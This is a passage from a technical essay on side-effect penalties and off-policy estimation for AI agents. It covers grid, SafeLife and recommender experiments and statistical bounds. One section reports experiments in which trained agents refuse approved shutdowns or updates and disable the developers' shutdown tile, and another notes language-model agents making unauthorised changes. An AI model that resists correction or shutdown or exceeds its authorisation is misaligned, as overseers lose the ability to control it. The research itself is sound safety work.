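| Build patterns near cells that grow at random | 39% | Higher (111%) |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
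| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In the third stage, side effects fell on all four tasks, even though the Q-values came from an agent with a different goal. Nothing corrected those values while the new agent spent millions of steps looking for behaviour with a high reward and a low estimated penalty. A fixed estimate can evidently remain useful under a good deal of optimisation, at least with a small penalty weight. At much higher weights, the agent stopped moving.

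But fewer side effects don't imply that the Q-values were accurate. On two tasks the penalised agent also learned to earn reward faster than the unpenalised one, and the researchers suggest that the penalty may have acted as a hint about the task. If so, part of its effect did not come from measuring lost options. The study reports how well agents learned to collect the auxiliary reward, but it doesn't compare the Q-values with true values.

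Indirect evidence suggests that poor estimates weakened the penalty. When the researchers compressed the images into 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, the auxiliary rewards were harder to learn and side effects usually increased. Rewards based on a random combination of pixels, with no learned compression, nearly halved side effects on the task with random growth but had little effect on the others. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also gave poor results, although using more had helped in the small grids, and the researchers had no explanation for the difference.

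The discount factor was 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps. Damage that appeared 100 steps later counted for only 5% of its full value, although episodes could last for hundreds of steps. A short horizon makes values easier to learn but leaves slow damage almost unpenalised.

A cruder penalty counted how many cells differed from the starting state, so it needed no counterfactual values. It prevented more side effects than the learned penalty on the red-cell task and the task with more green cells, but it reduced the agent's reward more on every task. Where cells grew at random, the agent usually got no reward, because the penalty counted all that growth as damage. The learned penalty was therefore most useful where the world changed by itself.

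The figures in the table may somewhat overstate the benefit of the penalties. The researchers evaluated the agents on the levels used in training, and the largest reduction in side effects came on the one task they had used to tune their settings. When they trained on more levels, side effects tended to rise. But even with a new level in every episode, agents trained with the worst version of the penalty caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty.

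### Estimated preferences and true ones

Carroll and colleagues could measure estimation error because their users were simulated. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. These preferences started near one point and gradually shifted to suit the content users expected to see. Two regions of the circle attracted users, and a recommender could earn more engagement by steering them into one of these regions.

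The dataset contained 10,000 records of users making ten choices each. Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 7,500 of these records to predict how preferences would change, given a known rule for how users choose among items. They then trained recommenders on both the simulated users and the learned model of them, with and without the penalty on preference shifts. They scored each recommender on the penalised objective described earlier, with equal weight on its three parts. A high score means that users enjoy the content and would have enjoyed it without the recommender's influence.

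| Recommender | True score | Estimated score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |

The estimates correctly put both penalised recommenders far above the others, although they reversed the order of the two penalised ones. The method worked for choosing between a harmful recommender and a safer one, but it overrated the most harmful recommender by the largest amount, giving it more than twice its true score.

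Nearly 90% of that error came from the part of the score that depends on the random recommender. Estimated current engagement was close to the true value (6.49 against 6.40). When engagement was judged by the preferences users would have had under random content, its true value was −1.83, meaning they would have disliked what they were now choosing. The estimate had the wrong sign, at +1.48.

The penalty depends on the gap between current engagement and engagement under those counterfactual preferences. For the harmful recommender, the true gap was 6.40 − (−1.83) = 8.23 and the estimated gap was 6.49 − 1.48 = 5.01. For the penalised recommender trained on the learned model, the true gap was 1.05 and the estimated gap was 1.37. The estimated difference between the two recommenders' gaps was therefore 3.64, about half the true difference of 7.18. A designer relying on these estimates would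 need about twice the correct penalty weight to compensate.

A lack of data on the random recommender probably doesn't explain the error. One of the two policies that produced the data showed the same content as the random recommender 80% of the time. If it chose independently at each step, about 11% of its ten-step records, or about 400 of the records used for training, matched the random recommender throughout. The learned model also did well at reproducing the average drift of preferences under random content.

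Long runs of one kind of content, which a recommender relies on to push users towards one taste, were much rarer in the data. Carroll and colleagues also found that predictions of counterfactual preferences were somewhat less accurate than their other predictions. They suggest this was because the network could recover a user's initial preferences but not the rest of the user's internal state, and because it had to predict the effects of a policy that differed from those in the data.

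Training a recommender to maximise the estimated score did not make the estimate misleading here. That recommender's true score was slightly above the estimate, and only 3% below the true score of the recommender trained on the simulated users. The penalty may have helped by keeping the recommender close to behaviour that the data covered. It may also have helped that the recommender had only six mixtures of content to choose from at each step.

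The experiment was easier than the real problem in other ways. The policies that produced the data chose content without using hidden information about users, so there were no unobserved confounders. Sequences lasted only ten steps, and the researchers supplied the rule that links preferences to choices. Predictions stayed good when that rule was moderately wrong and got worse when it was further off. Real users would also have more complicated reasons for changing their minds, and nobody could look up their true preferences to check the predictions.

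### Learning the value of refusing an update

Hudson tested the corrigibility transformation in two grids. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles that each shut it down 90% of the time. One tile represented the developers' approved way of stopping the agent, and the other an unauthorised way. The agent could press a button to disable either tile, and it could also refuse an approved request. It was meant to disable only the unauthorised tile, head for the goal and accept an approved request if one came.

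Hudson trained 64 agents with each method. The table shows the results when both tiles were active at the start.

| Training method | Accepted approved shutdown | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

Requests came only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. When the approved tile was inactive, all the agents with the transformation reached the goal, so corrigibility did not make them worse at the task. Agents that couldn't refuse a request usually prevented it from arriving instead.

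In the second grid, agents collected fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made the agent avoid unripe fruit from then on. With the transformation, agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test runs, compared with about 5% for standard training. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful (96%), but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided the fruit that triggered them.

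Hudson reports these behaviours but not the error in the estimated value of refusing. The acceptance rate is weak evidence about that error because, as shown earlier, the error can't make refusing look better than accepting. The agent's choice of route is a better test, though still an imprecise one. Reaching the goal was worth 32 points, discounted by 0.95 per step. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and a detour to disable the approved tile adds 4. If the agent refuses, the two routes are worth about 19.2 and 15.6 points, so each estimate could be wrong by nearly 1.8 points without changing the agent's route.

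The agents also had unusually good data about refusing. Before the main training in the first grid, they practised the best routes to the buttons and the goal for 512 episodes, refusing every shutdown request, so they were in effect running the policy whose value they needed to estimate. In the fruit grid, they first trained in a world without updates, where accepting and refusing lead to the same results.

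That second approach avoids real refusals, but it works only if refusing an update has no further consequences, as was the case in the fruit grid. Outside a grid, people who see an agent refuse a correction might cut its power or stop cooperating with it, and data from a world without corrections would not include those reactions.

The descriptions of the two experiments don't mention Hudson's suggestion of having actions that accept an update sometimes result in a refusal during the main training. Those refusals would have to fade out for the final agent to accept every update.

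How much this technique would help depends on how often update requests arrive. If the refusal rate fell steadily from 50% to zero over the 1,024 episodes of main training in the first grid, and 90% of episodes included a request, the agent would refuse about 230 times. If only one episode in 1,000 included a request, it would probably never refuse. Once the refusals stop, no new data can correct the estimate, even if the agent later moves into unfamiliar situations.

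### Side effects of language-model agents

Unwanted side effects are still common in agents built on current language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and checked whether they changed anything the user had not authorised. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% when instructions were clear and the difficulty lay in how the files or tools were connected. The benchmark measures side effects but does not train agents to avoid them. It compares each agent's changes with an explicit limit on what the user allowed, so it does not require an estimate of what another policy would have done.

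Overman and Bayati tested their variant of the attainable utility preservation penalty, which replaces Q-values with ratings, in a text-based adventure game. One language model proposed scores for the available actions, and five smaller models rated each action for qualities such as honesty and avoidance of harm. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

After every step, the method raised λ if the chosen action had caused an avoidable violation and lowered it otherwise. With a target rate of 10%, for example, the increase was 0.09 and the decrease was 0.01.

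| Target violation rate | Actual violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

Averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, the loosest target cut violations by about 40% without lowering reward, while the strictest lowered reward by about a quarter. A separate test on software repairs also came close to its targets.

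The close match doesn't mean that the ratings measured harm accurately. If they barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, violations continue and λ rises until even a small difference in ratings changes the agent's choice. The feedback corrects the size of the penalty but doesn't improve the ratings, and the higher λ also increases the penalty on harmless actions with unusual ratings. The feedback also relies on recognising violations after they happen. In the game, another copy of the model that chose the actions judged whether they were violations, so any kind of harm the model failed to recognise would have left λ unchanged.

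## Which safeguards let an unreliable estimate carry a penalty?

In the experiments with grids, SafeLife and recommenders, researchers trained agents using a single best guess of each counterfactual value. Engineers can instead penalise the worst harm consistent with the data, deliberately collect data about the baseline, correct the penalty weight as losses occur, or use a limit that doesn't require a counterfactual value. These safeguards fail under different conditions.

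### Penalising the worst plausible harm

A cautious designer can replace the best guess with an upper confidence bound on harm. At 95% confidence, the bound falls below the true harm in at most 5% of logs, provided that coverage is good and no hidden cause influenced the recorded actions. The simplest version adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the reweighted average. If each record's weighted harm lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

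true harm ≤ weighted average + b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Suppose there are ten decisions between two actions. The behaviour policy chose by coin flip, and the target policy always takes the first action. A record that matches the target policy throughout has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other record has a weight of 0. If harm runs from 0 to 1, then b is 1,024, and a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes

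n = b² · ln(1/δ) / (2 × 0.1²) = 1,024² × 3.00 / 0.02 ≈ 157 million records.

Running the target policy would make b equal to 1, so about 150 runs would be enough. Each further decision quadruples the number of records needed, but the number of runs stays at about 150.

Hoeffding's margin is so large because it depends on the largest weight that could occur, however rare that weight is. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a bound that depends mainly on the observed variance. They cap each weighted result at a number c, which can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value:

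true value ≥ capped average − √( 2s² · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is the variance of the capped results. In the coin-flip example the variance is at most 1,023. Even with c at 1,024, so that the cap changes nothing, a total margin of 0.1 takes about 920,000 records instead of 157 million.

Thomas and colleagues compared several bounds using 100,000 trajectories of 20 decisions each from a simplified version of the MountainCar task. The largest possible weighted result was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

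| Method | 95% lower bound on a value between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Variance-based bound without a cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
| Variance-based bound with a cap | 0.154 |

The cap was chosen using a twentieth of the data and the bound was calculated from the rest, because using the same records for both would invalidate the guarantee.

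Capping the weighted harm would understate it, as truncation did earlier. For a penalty, engineers should therefore apply the method to the absence of harm, 1 − G, where G is the harm in a record. If L is the lower bound on the average of 1 − G, then average harm is at most 1 − L, and capping can only raise this upper bound.

Reweighting the absence of harm also deals with missing coverage. Suppose 30% of the target policy's trajectories contain an action that the behaviour policy never took. Reweighting gives those trajectories no weight, so engineers who reweight harm count them as harmless. If they reweight the absence of harm instead, those trajectories count as fully harmful, and the upper bound on harm averages at least 30%. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound remains valid when coverage is missing, so the upper bound on harm derived from it is valid too.

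### Tighter bounds and their assumptions

Later methods need less data because they assume more. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) start from self-normalised importance sampling and correct for its bias by simulating the weights that the behaviour policy could have produced. In their tests, this gave tighter bounds and better choices between policies than competing methods. The method applies only to single decisions, needs a known behaviour policy, and assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward.

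For long horizons, *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives an interval for a policy's value without using importance weights. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value given by any Q-function that belongs to a chosen family and fits the recorded steps closely enough. In the earlier example, functions that valued waiting at 14 and at 26 shipments both fitted the log perfectly, so the interval would contain both values if the family contained both functions. The guarantee that the interval covers the policy's true value depends on the family containing the true Q-function, which the log can't confirm.

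*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) uses the bootstrap, which resamples the log with replacement many times and recalculates the estimate each time. One of the paper's methods fits a model of the world to each sample and takes a low percentile of the resulting values as the lower bound. This method needs far less data than the earlier bounds, but its actual error rate only approximately matches the stated one. If the model's form is wrong, more data may not remove the bias.

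All these methods bound an average. A guaranteed loss of 1 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 have the same average, but a designer may care much more about the second. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, bounds the whole distribution of outcomes by reweighting the share of records below each value. Engineers can then bound the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, which is 1 for the guaranteed loss and 20 for the gamble. The method requires known action probabilities and good coverage, and its variance still grows exponentially with the horizon.

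### What a cautious penalty costs

An upper bound that is reliable for one policy can be too low when a search picks the lowest bound among many. In the earlier example, 100 policies each cause 10 units of harm, and the standard errors are 1 for half of them and 3 for the rest. The usual one-sided 95% bound adds 1.64 standard errors to each estimate. The lowest bound averages 9.4 among the well-measured policies and 8.2 among the badly measured ones, so the search still picks a badly measured policy and understates its harm. A bound that holds for all 100 policies at once adds 3.29 standard errors. This raises the averages to 11.0 and 13.1, and the search now favours a well-measured policy.

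Wider margins also penalise harmless actions. In the warehouse at λ = 1, going round has a true penalty of 0 and beats waiting by 4 points, so a margin above 4 shipments makes the robot wait. Uneven margins can do worse, making the robot choose the more harmful action even when neither action's bound understates its harm. If old robots nearly always pushed, the log contains many pushes and few detours, so going round gets the larger margin. Once that margin exceeds the one for pushing by more than 1 shipment, the robot pushes.

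### Testing on fresh data and keeping the old policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a lower bound as a pass-or-fail test instead of a penalty. The method uses a fifth of the log to choose one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. If the lower bound on the candidate's value reaches a required level, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the engineers keep the old policy. The probability of returning a policy whose value is below the required level is at most δ, however badly the search overfits.

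Engineers can set the required level relative to a baseline policy. Cho and colleagues require a new policy to keep a set share of the baseline's value on every "guardrail" outcome, meaning one it must not damage. If the staff would make 20 shipments while the robot waits, and the required share is 95%, the minimum is 19. Pushing leads to only 16, so it fails however much task reward it earns, and nobody has to choose a penalty weight. The baseline's value may also be an estimate, because the baseline need not be the policy that produced the log.

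The fallback is only as safe as the old policy. If the old robots pushed crates, they will keep pushing them after a failed test. The guarantee also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the log, and it doesn't cover hidden causes unless the engineers widen the bounds with a sensitivity analysis.

Repeated tests weaken the guarantee. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit on the chance of at least one error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the limit for each round. With 20 rounds at 5% each, the overall limit is 100%, which is no guarantee. Testing each round at 0.25% restores an overall limit of 5% and, with Hoeffding's inequality, only doubles the number of records needed per test.

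Approximate tests need less data than strict ones, but a test that works for a lower bound on returns can fail for an upper bound on rare harm. Thomas and colleagues compared three lower bounds on skewed data resembling importance-weighted returns, using 100,000 trials and samples of 20 to 2,000. Their strict bound never failed, the t-test failed less often than the permitted 5% in small samples, and the bootstrap failed about 5% of the time. Now suppose we want an upper bound on the rate of an accident that happens once in 1,000 runs, and a log contains 1,000 runs of the policy. About 37% of such logs contain no accident. The t-test and the bootstrap then both put the upper bound at 0, because every recorded outcome is the same.

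A safe system also needs a rule for when the log can't support an estimate. Setting the penalty to 0 in those situations would reward the agent for finding gaps in the data. Engineers can instead make the agent take the baseline action or ask a person, and apply the same rule when the effective sample size is too small. But an agent that always avoids unfamiliar actions never produces records of them, so the gaps in the log remain.

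### Collecting data about the baseline on purpose

Often the easiest way to fill a gap in the data is to run the baseline occasionally at random. Randomising whole runs works much better than randomising single steps, because single-step randomisation almost never produces a long wait. If the robot makes one random decision at each blocked aisle and commits to waiting in one case out of ten, 1,500 blocked aisles give about 150 complete waits. That is enough to estimate an outcome between 0 and 1 with Hoeffding's margin of 0.1.

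Random choice also rules out hidden causes, as it did for the small share of random contacts in the debt-collection simulator. In the warehouse, waiting earns 4 points less than going round, so waiting one time in ten loses only 0.4 points per blocked aisle on average. The loss from letting an agent refuse some corrections could be far larger.

Engineers can also design the data-gathering policy to make each record more informative. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the behaviour policy that gives the lowest variance while keeping its expected cost within a limit:

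cost of behaviour policy ≤ (1 + ε) × cost of target policy.

The method first estimates the necessary values from an existing log, then works backwards from the last decision to the first. If these values are exact, the new policy's variance is never higher than that of running the target policy.

In simulated robot tasks with ε = 0, the method matched the accuracy of 1,000 ordinary runs with 25% to 57.5% less total cost. A method that ignored safety was slightly more accurate per run in grid worlds, but each of its runs incurred about 1.6 times the cost of a run of the target policy. If the initial log is too small, the designed policy may be inaccurate, and Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy instead.

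These savings can disappear when the quantity to be measured is the harm itself. Suppose a target policy pushes the crate 10% of the time, and to keep the example simple, every push costs the staff exactly 4 shipments while going round costs nothing. The expected loss is 0.4. If the behaviour policy pushes with probability m, the variance of one weighted record is

0.4² / m − 0.4².

At m = 0.1, which is the target policy itself, the variance is 1.44. Doubling the pushes lowers it to 0.64. But the informative records are the harmful ones, so the limit at ε = 0 allows no pushes beyond the target policy's 10%, and the method brings no improvement.

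The limit also keeps the experiment only about as safe as running the target policy, so it offers little protection if that policy is the dangerous behaviour the penalty refers to.

### Running the other policy in a copy

When an environment can return to an earlier state, engineers can save that state, run the agent in one copy and the baseline in another, and compare the outcomes without reweighting anything. Text generation allows this because a program can restore the words written so far exactly. For example, *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of individual tokens by generating continuations from them.

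These checks take computing time. Hoeffding's inequality implies that engineers need about 150 runs per branch to estimate an outcome between 0 and 1 with a margin of 0.1. A penalty with 30 auxiliary rewards and two branches would need 9,000 runs for every state it covers, and the engineers would first have to find a good policy for each reward. They could reserve the checks for decisions that look hard to reverse, but they would then need a reliable way to recognise those decisions.

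A copy of the agent's environment contains only what someone put into it. A snapshot of a company's computers can restore deleted files and altered databases, but it can't take back an email that has reached a customer. A script that simulates the customer produces only the reactions its programmers thought of. If a simulated warehouse leaves out the crate's tilt, it will run both branches with the wrong crate, and more runs will make the estimated difference between the branches more precise without correcting the error.

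An agent can repeatedly refuse correction, such as a shutdown, in a simulated copy of the world without immediate danger to anyone. But the value of refusing depends on how operators would react, which is the part of the world the copy represents least reliably.

### Adjusting the penalty weight to observed losses

Instead of improving the penalty, engineers can change its weight in response to what happens. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a single number after every decision. For a penalty weight, the rule is

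λ ← λ + η · (loss − target).

The loss lies between 0 and 1, and η scales each adjustment to λ. With a target of 5% and η = 1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95, and 19 decisions with a loss of 0 return it to its previous value.

The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. Write ℓ_t for the loss at decision t and ε for the target. After T decisions,

λ_{T+1} = λ₁ + η · Σ (ℓ_t − ε),

average loss = ε + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁) / (ηT),

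average loss ≤ ε + [ (λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K ] / T.

The second line only rearranges the first. The third assumes what Lekeufack and colleagues call eventual safety, which means that if λ stays at or above some level λ_safe for K decisions, the average loss over those decisions is at most the target. Each decision can raise λ by at most η, and K such decisions can't raise it overall. If λ starts no more than η above λ_safe, it therefore never exceeds λ_safe + Kη.

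Suppose λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 10, K is 1 and the target is 5%. With η = 0.1, the bound on the average loss is 15.1% after 1,000 decisions and 6.0% after 10,000. Raising η to 1 lowers the bound after 1,000 decisions to 6.1%, but makes λ swing more sharply.

This derivation does not depend on the accuracy of the penalty or on any assumption about how the world behaves. If the engineers estimate the penalty for pushing at 1 shipment instead of 4, pushing looks better than going round until λ reaches 3, and repeated losses will raise λ to that level. In a simulated stock-trading test, Lekeufack and colleagues gave the agent forecasts that were slightly worse than chance (their correlation with actual returns was −0.05). The rule still kept losses within the yearly limit of 25%, although the agent made poor returns. Overman and Bayati use the same rule to set the weight of their penalty, which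 is modelled on attainable utility preservation.

If the estimated penalty for pushing is exactly 0, the rule fails because no value of λ can change the robot's choice. Engineers can prevent this by switching to a safe action whenever λ passes λ_safe, regardless of the penalties. This requires a safe action, such as waiting at a crate, and doing nothing isn't always safe, for example in a moving car.

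The rule also pushes the average loss towards the target instead of minimising it. If there are no losses, λ keeps falling until one occurs. Suppose a wedged crate counts as a loss of 1 and a push wedges the crate four times in ten. A 5% target then leads the robot to push at about one blocked aisle in eight, even though going round would cause no losses.

A test with recorded pedestrians shows that an average can guarantee little. A simulated robot crossed a busy junction, and the rule set the weight of a penalty for getting close to people. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

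| Planner | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.1 m | 0.2 m | Yes | 8.6 s |
| Adjusted weight, η = 50 | 3.3 m | 0.6 m | Yes | 20.0 s |
| Adjusted weight, η = 100 | 3.8 m | 1.1 m | No | 17.4 s |
| Adjusted weight, η = 1,000 | 3.6 m | 1.3 m | No | 16.2 s |
| Fixed heavy penalty | 6.3 m | 2.3 m | No | Never arrived |

Every planner met the target, including the two that hit someone. When η was 100 or more, the robot adjusted quickly enough to avoid collisions in this scene and still reached its goal. The guarantee applies to the average and does not cover collisions.

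The rule caps every loss at 1, so one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the average loss. The rule also raises λ only after the catastrophe, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

The rule also works only if somebody detects the losses. If a detector misses half of them, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. If staff discover wedged crates only at the end of a shift, λ keeps falling during the shift while the robot continues to push crates. Lost options are even harder to observe, because a blocked storage bay causes no visible loss until somebody needs it.

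Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that uses a log to choose λ before deployment. This version requires the loss that each recorded situation would have produced under every candidate λ, so the engineers would again have to estimate the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Some safeguards need no counterfactual value at all. One is to limit how far the agent's policy π may move from a trusted policy π₀. If no action is more than β times as likely under π as under π₀ in the same situation, then for a single decision

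E_π[harm] = E_π₀[ (π/π₀) · harm ] ≤ β · E_π₀[harm].

If the trusted policy causes harm in 0.1% of cases and β is 5, the new policy causes it in at most 0.5%. This is the only safeguard here whose limit applies to every kind of harm at once, including kinds nobody thought to measure.

When a policy makes many decisions, the limit must apply to the whole trajectory because the ratios multiply. The ratios can grow in the same way across training rounds if each round limits only the distance from the previous policy. Chen and colleagues note that one well-known training method of this kind can exceed its cost limit at every update.

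Choosing β, the limit on divergence, is difficult because designers usually know how much harm they can accept, not how much divergence produces it. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that learning this relationship by trial and error requires real trials. Their method instead reweights the trusted policy's records to estimate the harm at each value of β, and adds a margin to each estimate. It then raises β from the most cautious value and stops before the estimate exceeds the acceptable harm. Suppose the acceptable harm is 5%, and the estimates at β = 1, 2, 4 and 8, margin included, are 1%, 2%, 6% and 4%. The method chooses 2. Picking the largest β with an acceptable estimate would give 8, but that rule tends to select estimates that are low by chance.

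The designers can then run the new policy without retraining it, rejecting some of its proposed actions to keep it within the limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm stays within the chosen tolerance for logs of any size if losses are bounded and the world responds to actions as it did before. They tested the method on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules. A moderate limit sometimes improved the designs because the system wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible molecules.

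A divergence limit preserves the trusted policy's faults as well as its strengths. If the old robots pushed 95% of the time and went round 5% of the time, β = 2 allows the new robot to go round at most 10% of the time. The rest of the time it must push or wait, even though going round is harmless. The limit also permits any harmful action that was already likely enough under the trusted policy, and a search for high reward can concentrate on those actions.

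### Penalising measured costs

The other way to avoid counterfactual values is to penalise events that sensors record while the agent runs, such as collisions, broken objects or missed shipments. The agent's own runs supply the data, so new runs can expose an error in the estimated penalty.

A penalty based on measured outcomes doesn't separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. Suppose engineers penalise the warehouse robot whenever the staff make fewer than 19 shipments in a shift. On a quiet shift the staff make about 16 whatever the robot does, so the robot is penalised for a shortage of orders. On a busy shift they would make 24, so the robot can prevent five shipments without being penalised. To correct for this, the engineers would have to estimate how many shipments the staff would have made without the robot's interference, which is the baseline value they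 were trying to avoid estimating.

The engineers also can't measure harm until the agent causes some, unless they train the agent in a simulator. And sensors record only events. A robot that disables its off-switch breaks nothing and misses no shipments, so the sensors record no harm until someone tries to switch it off.
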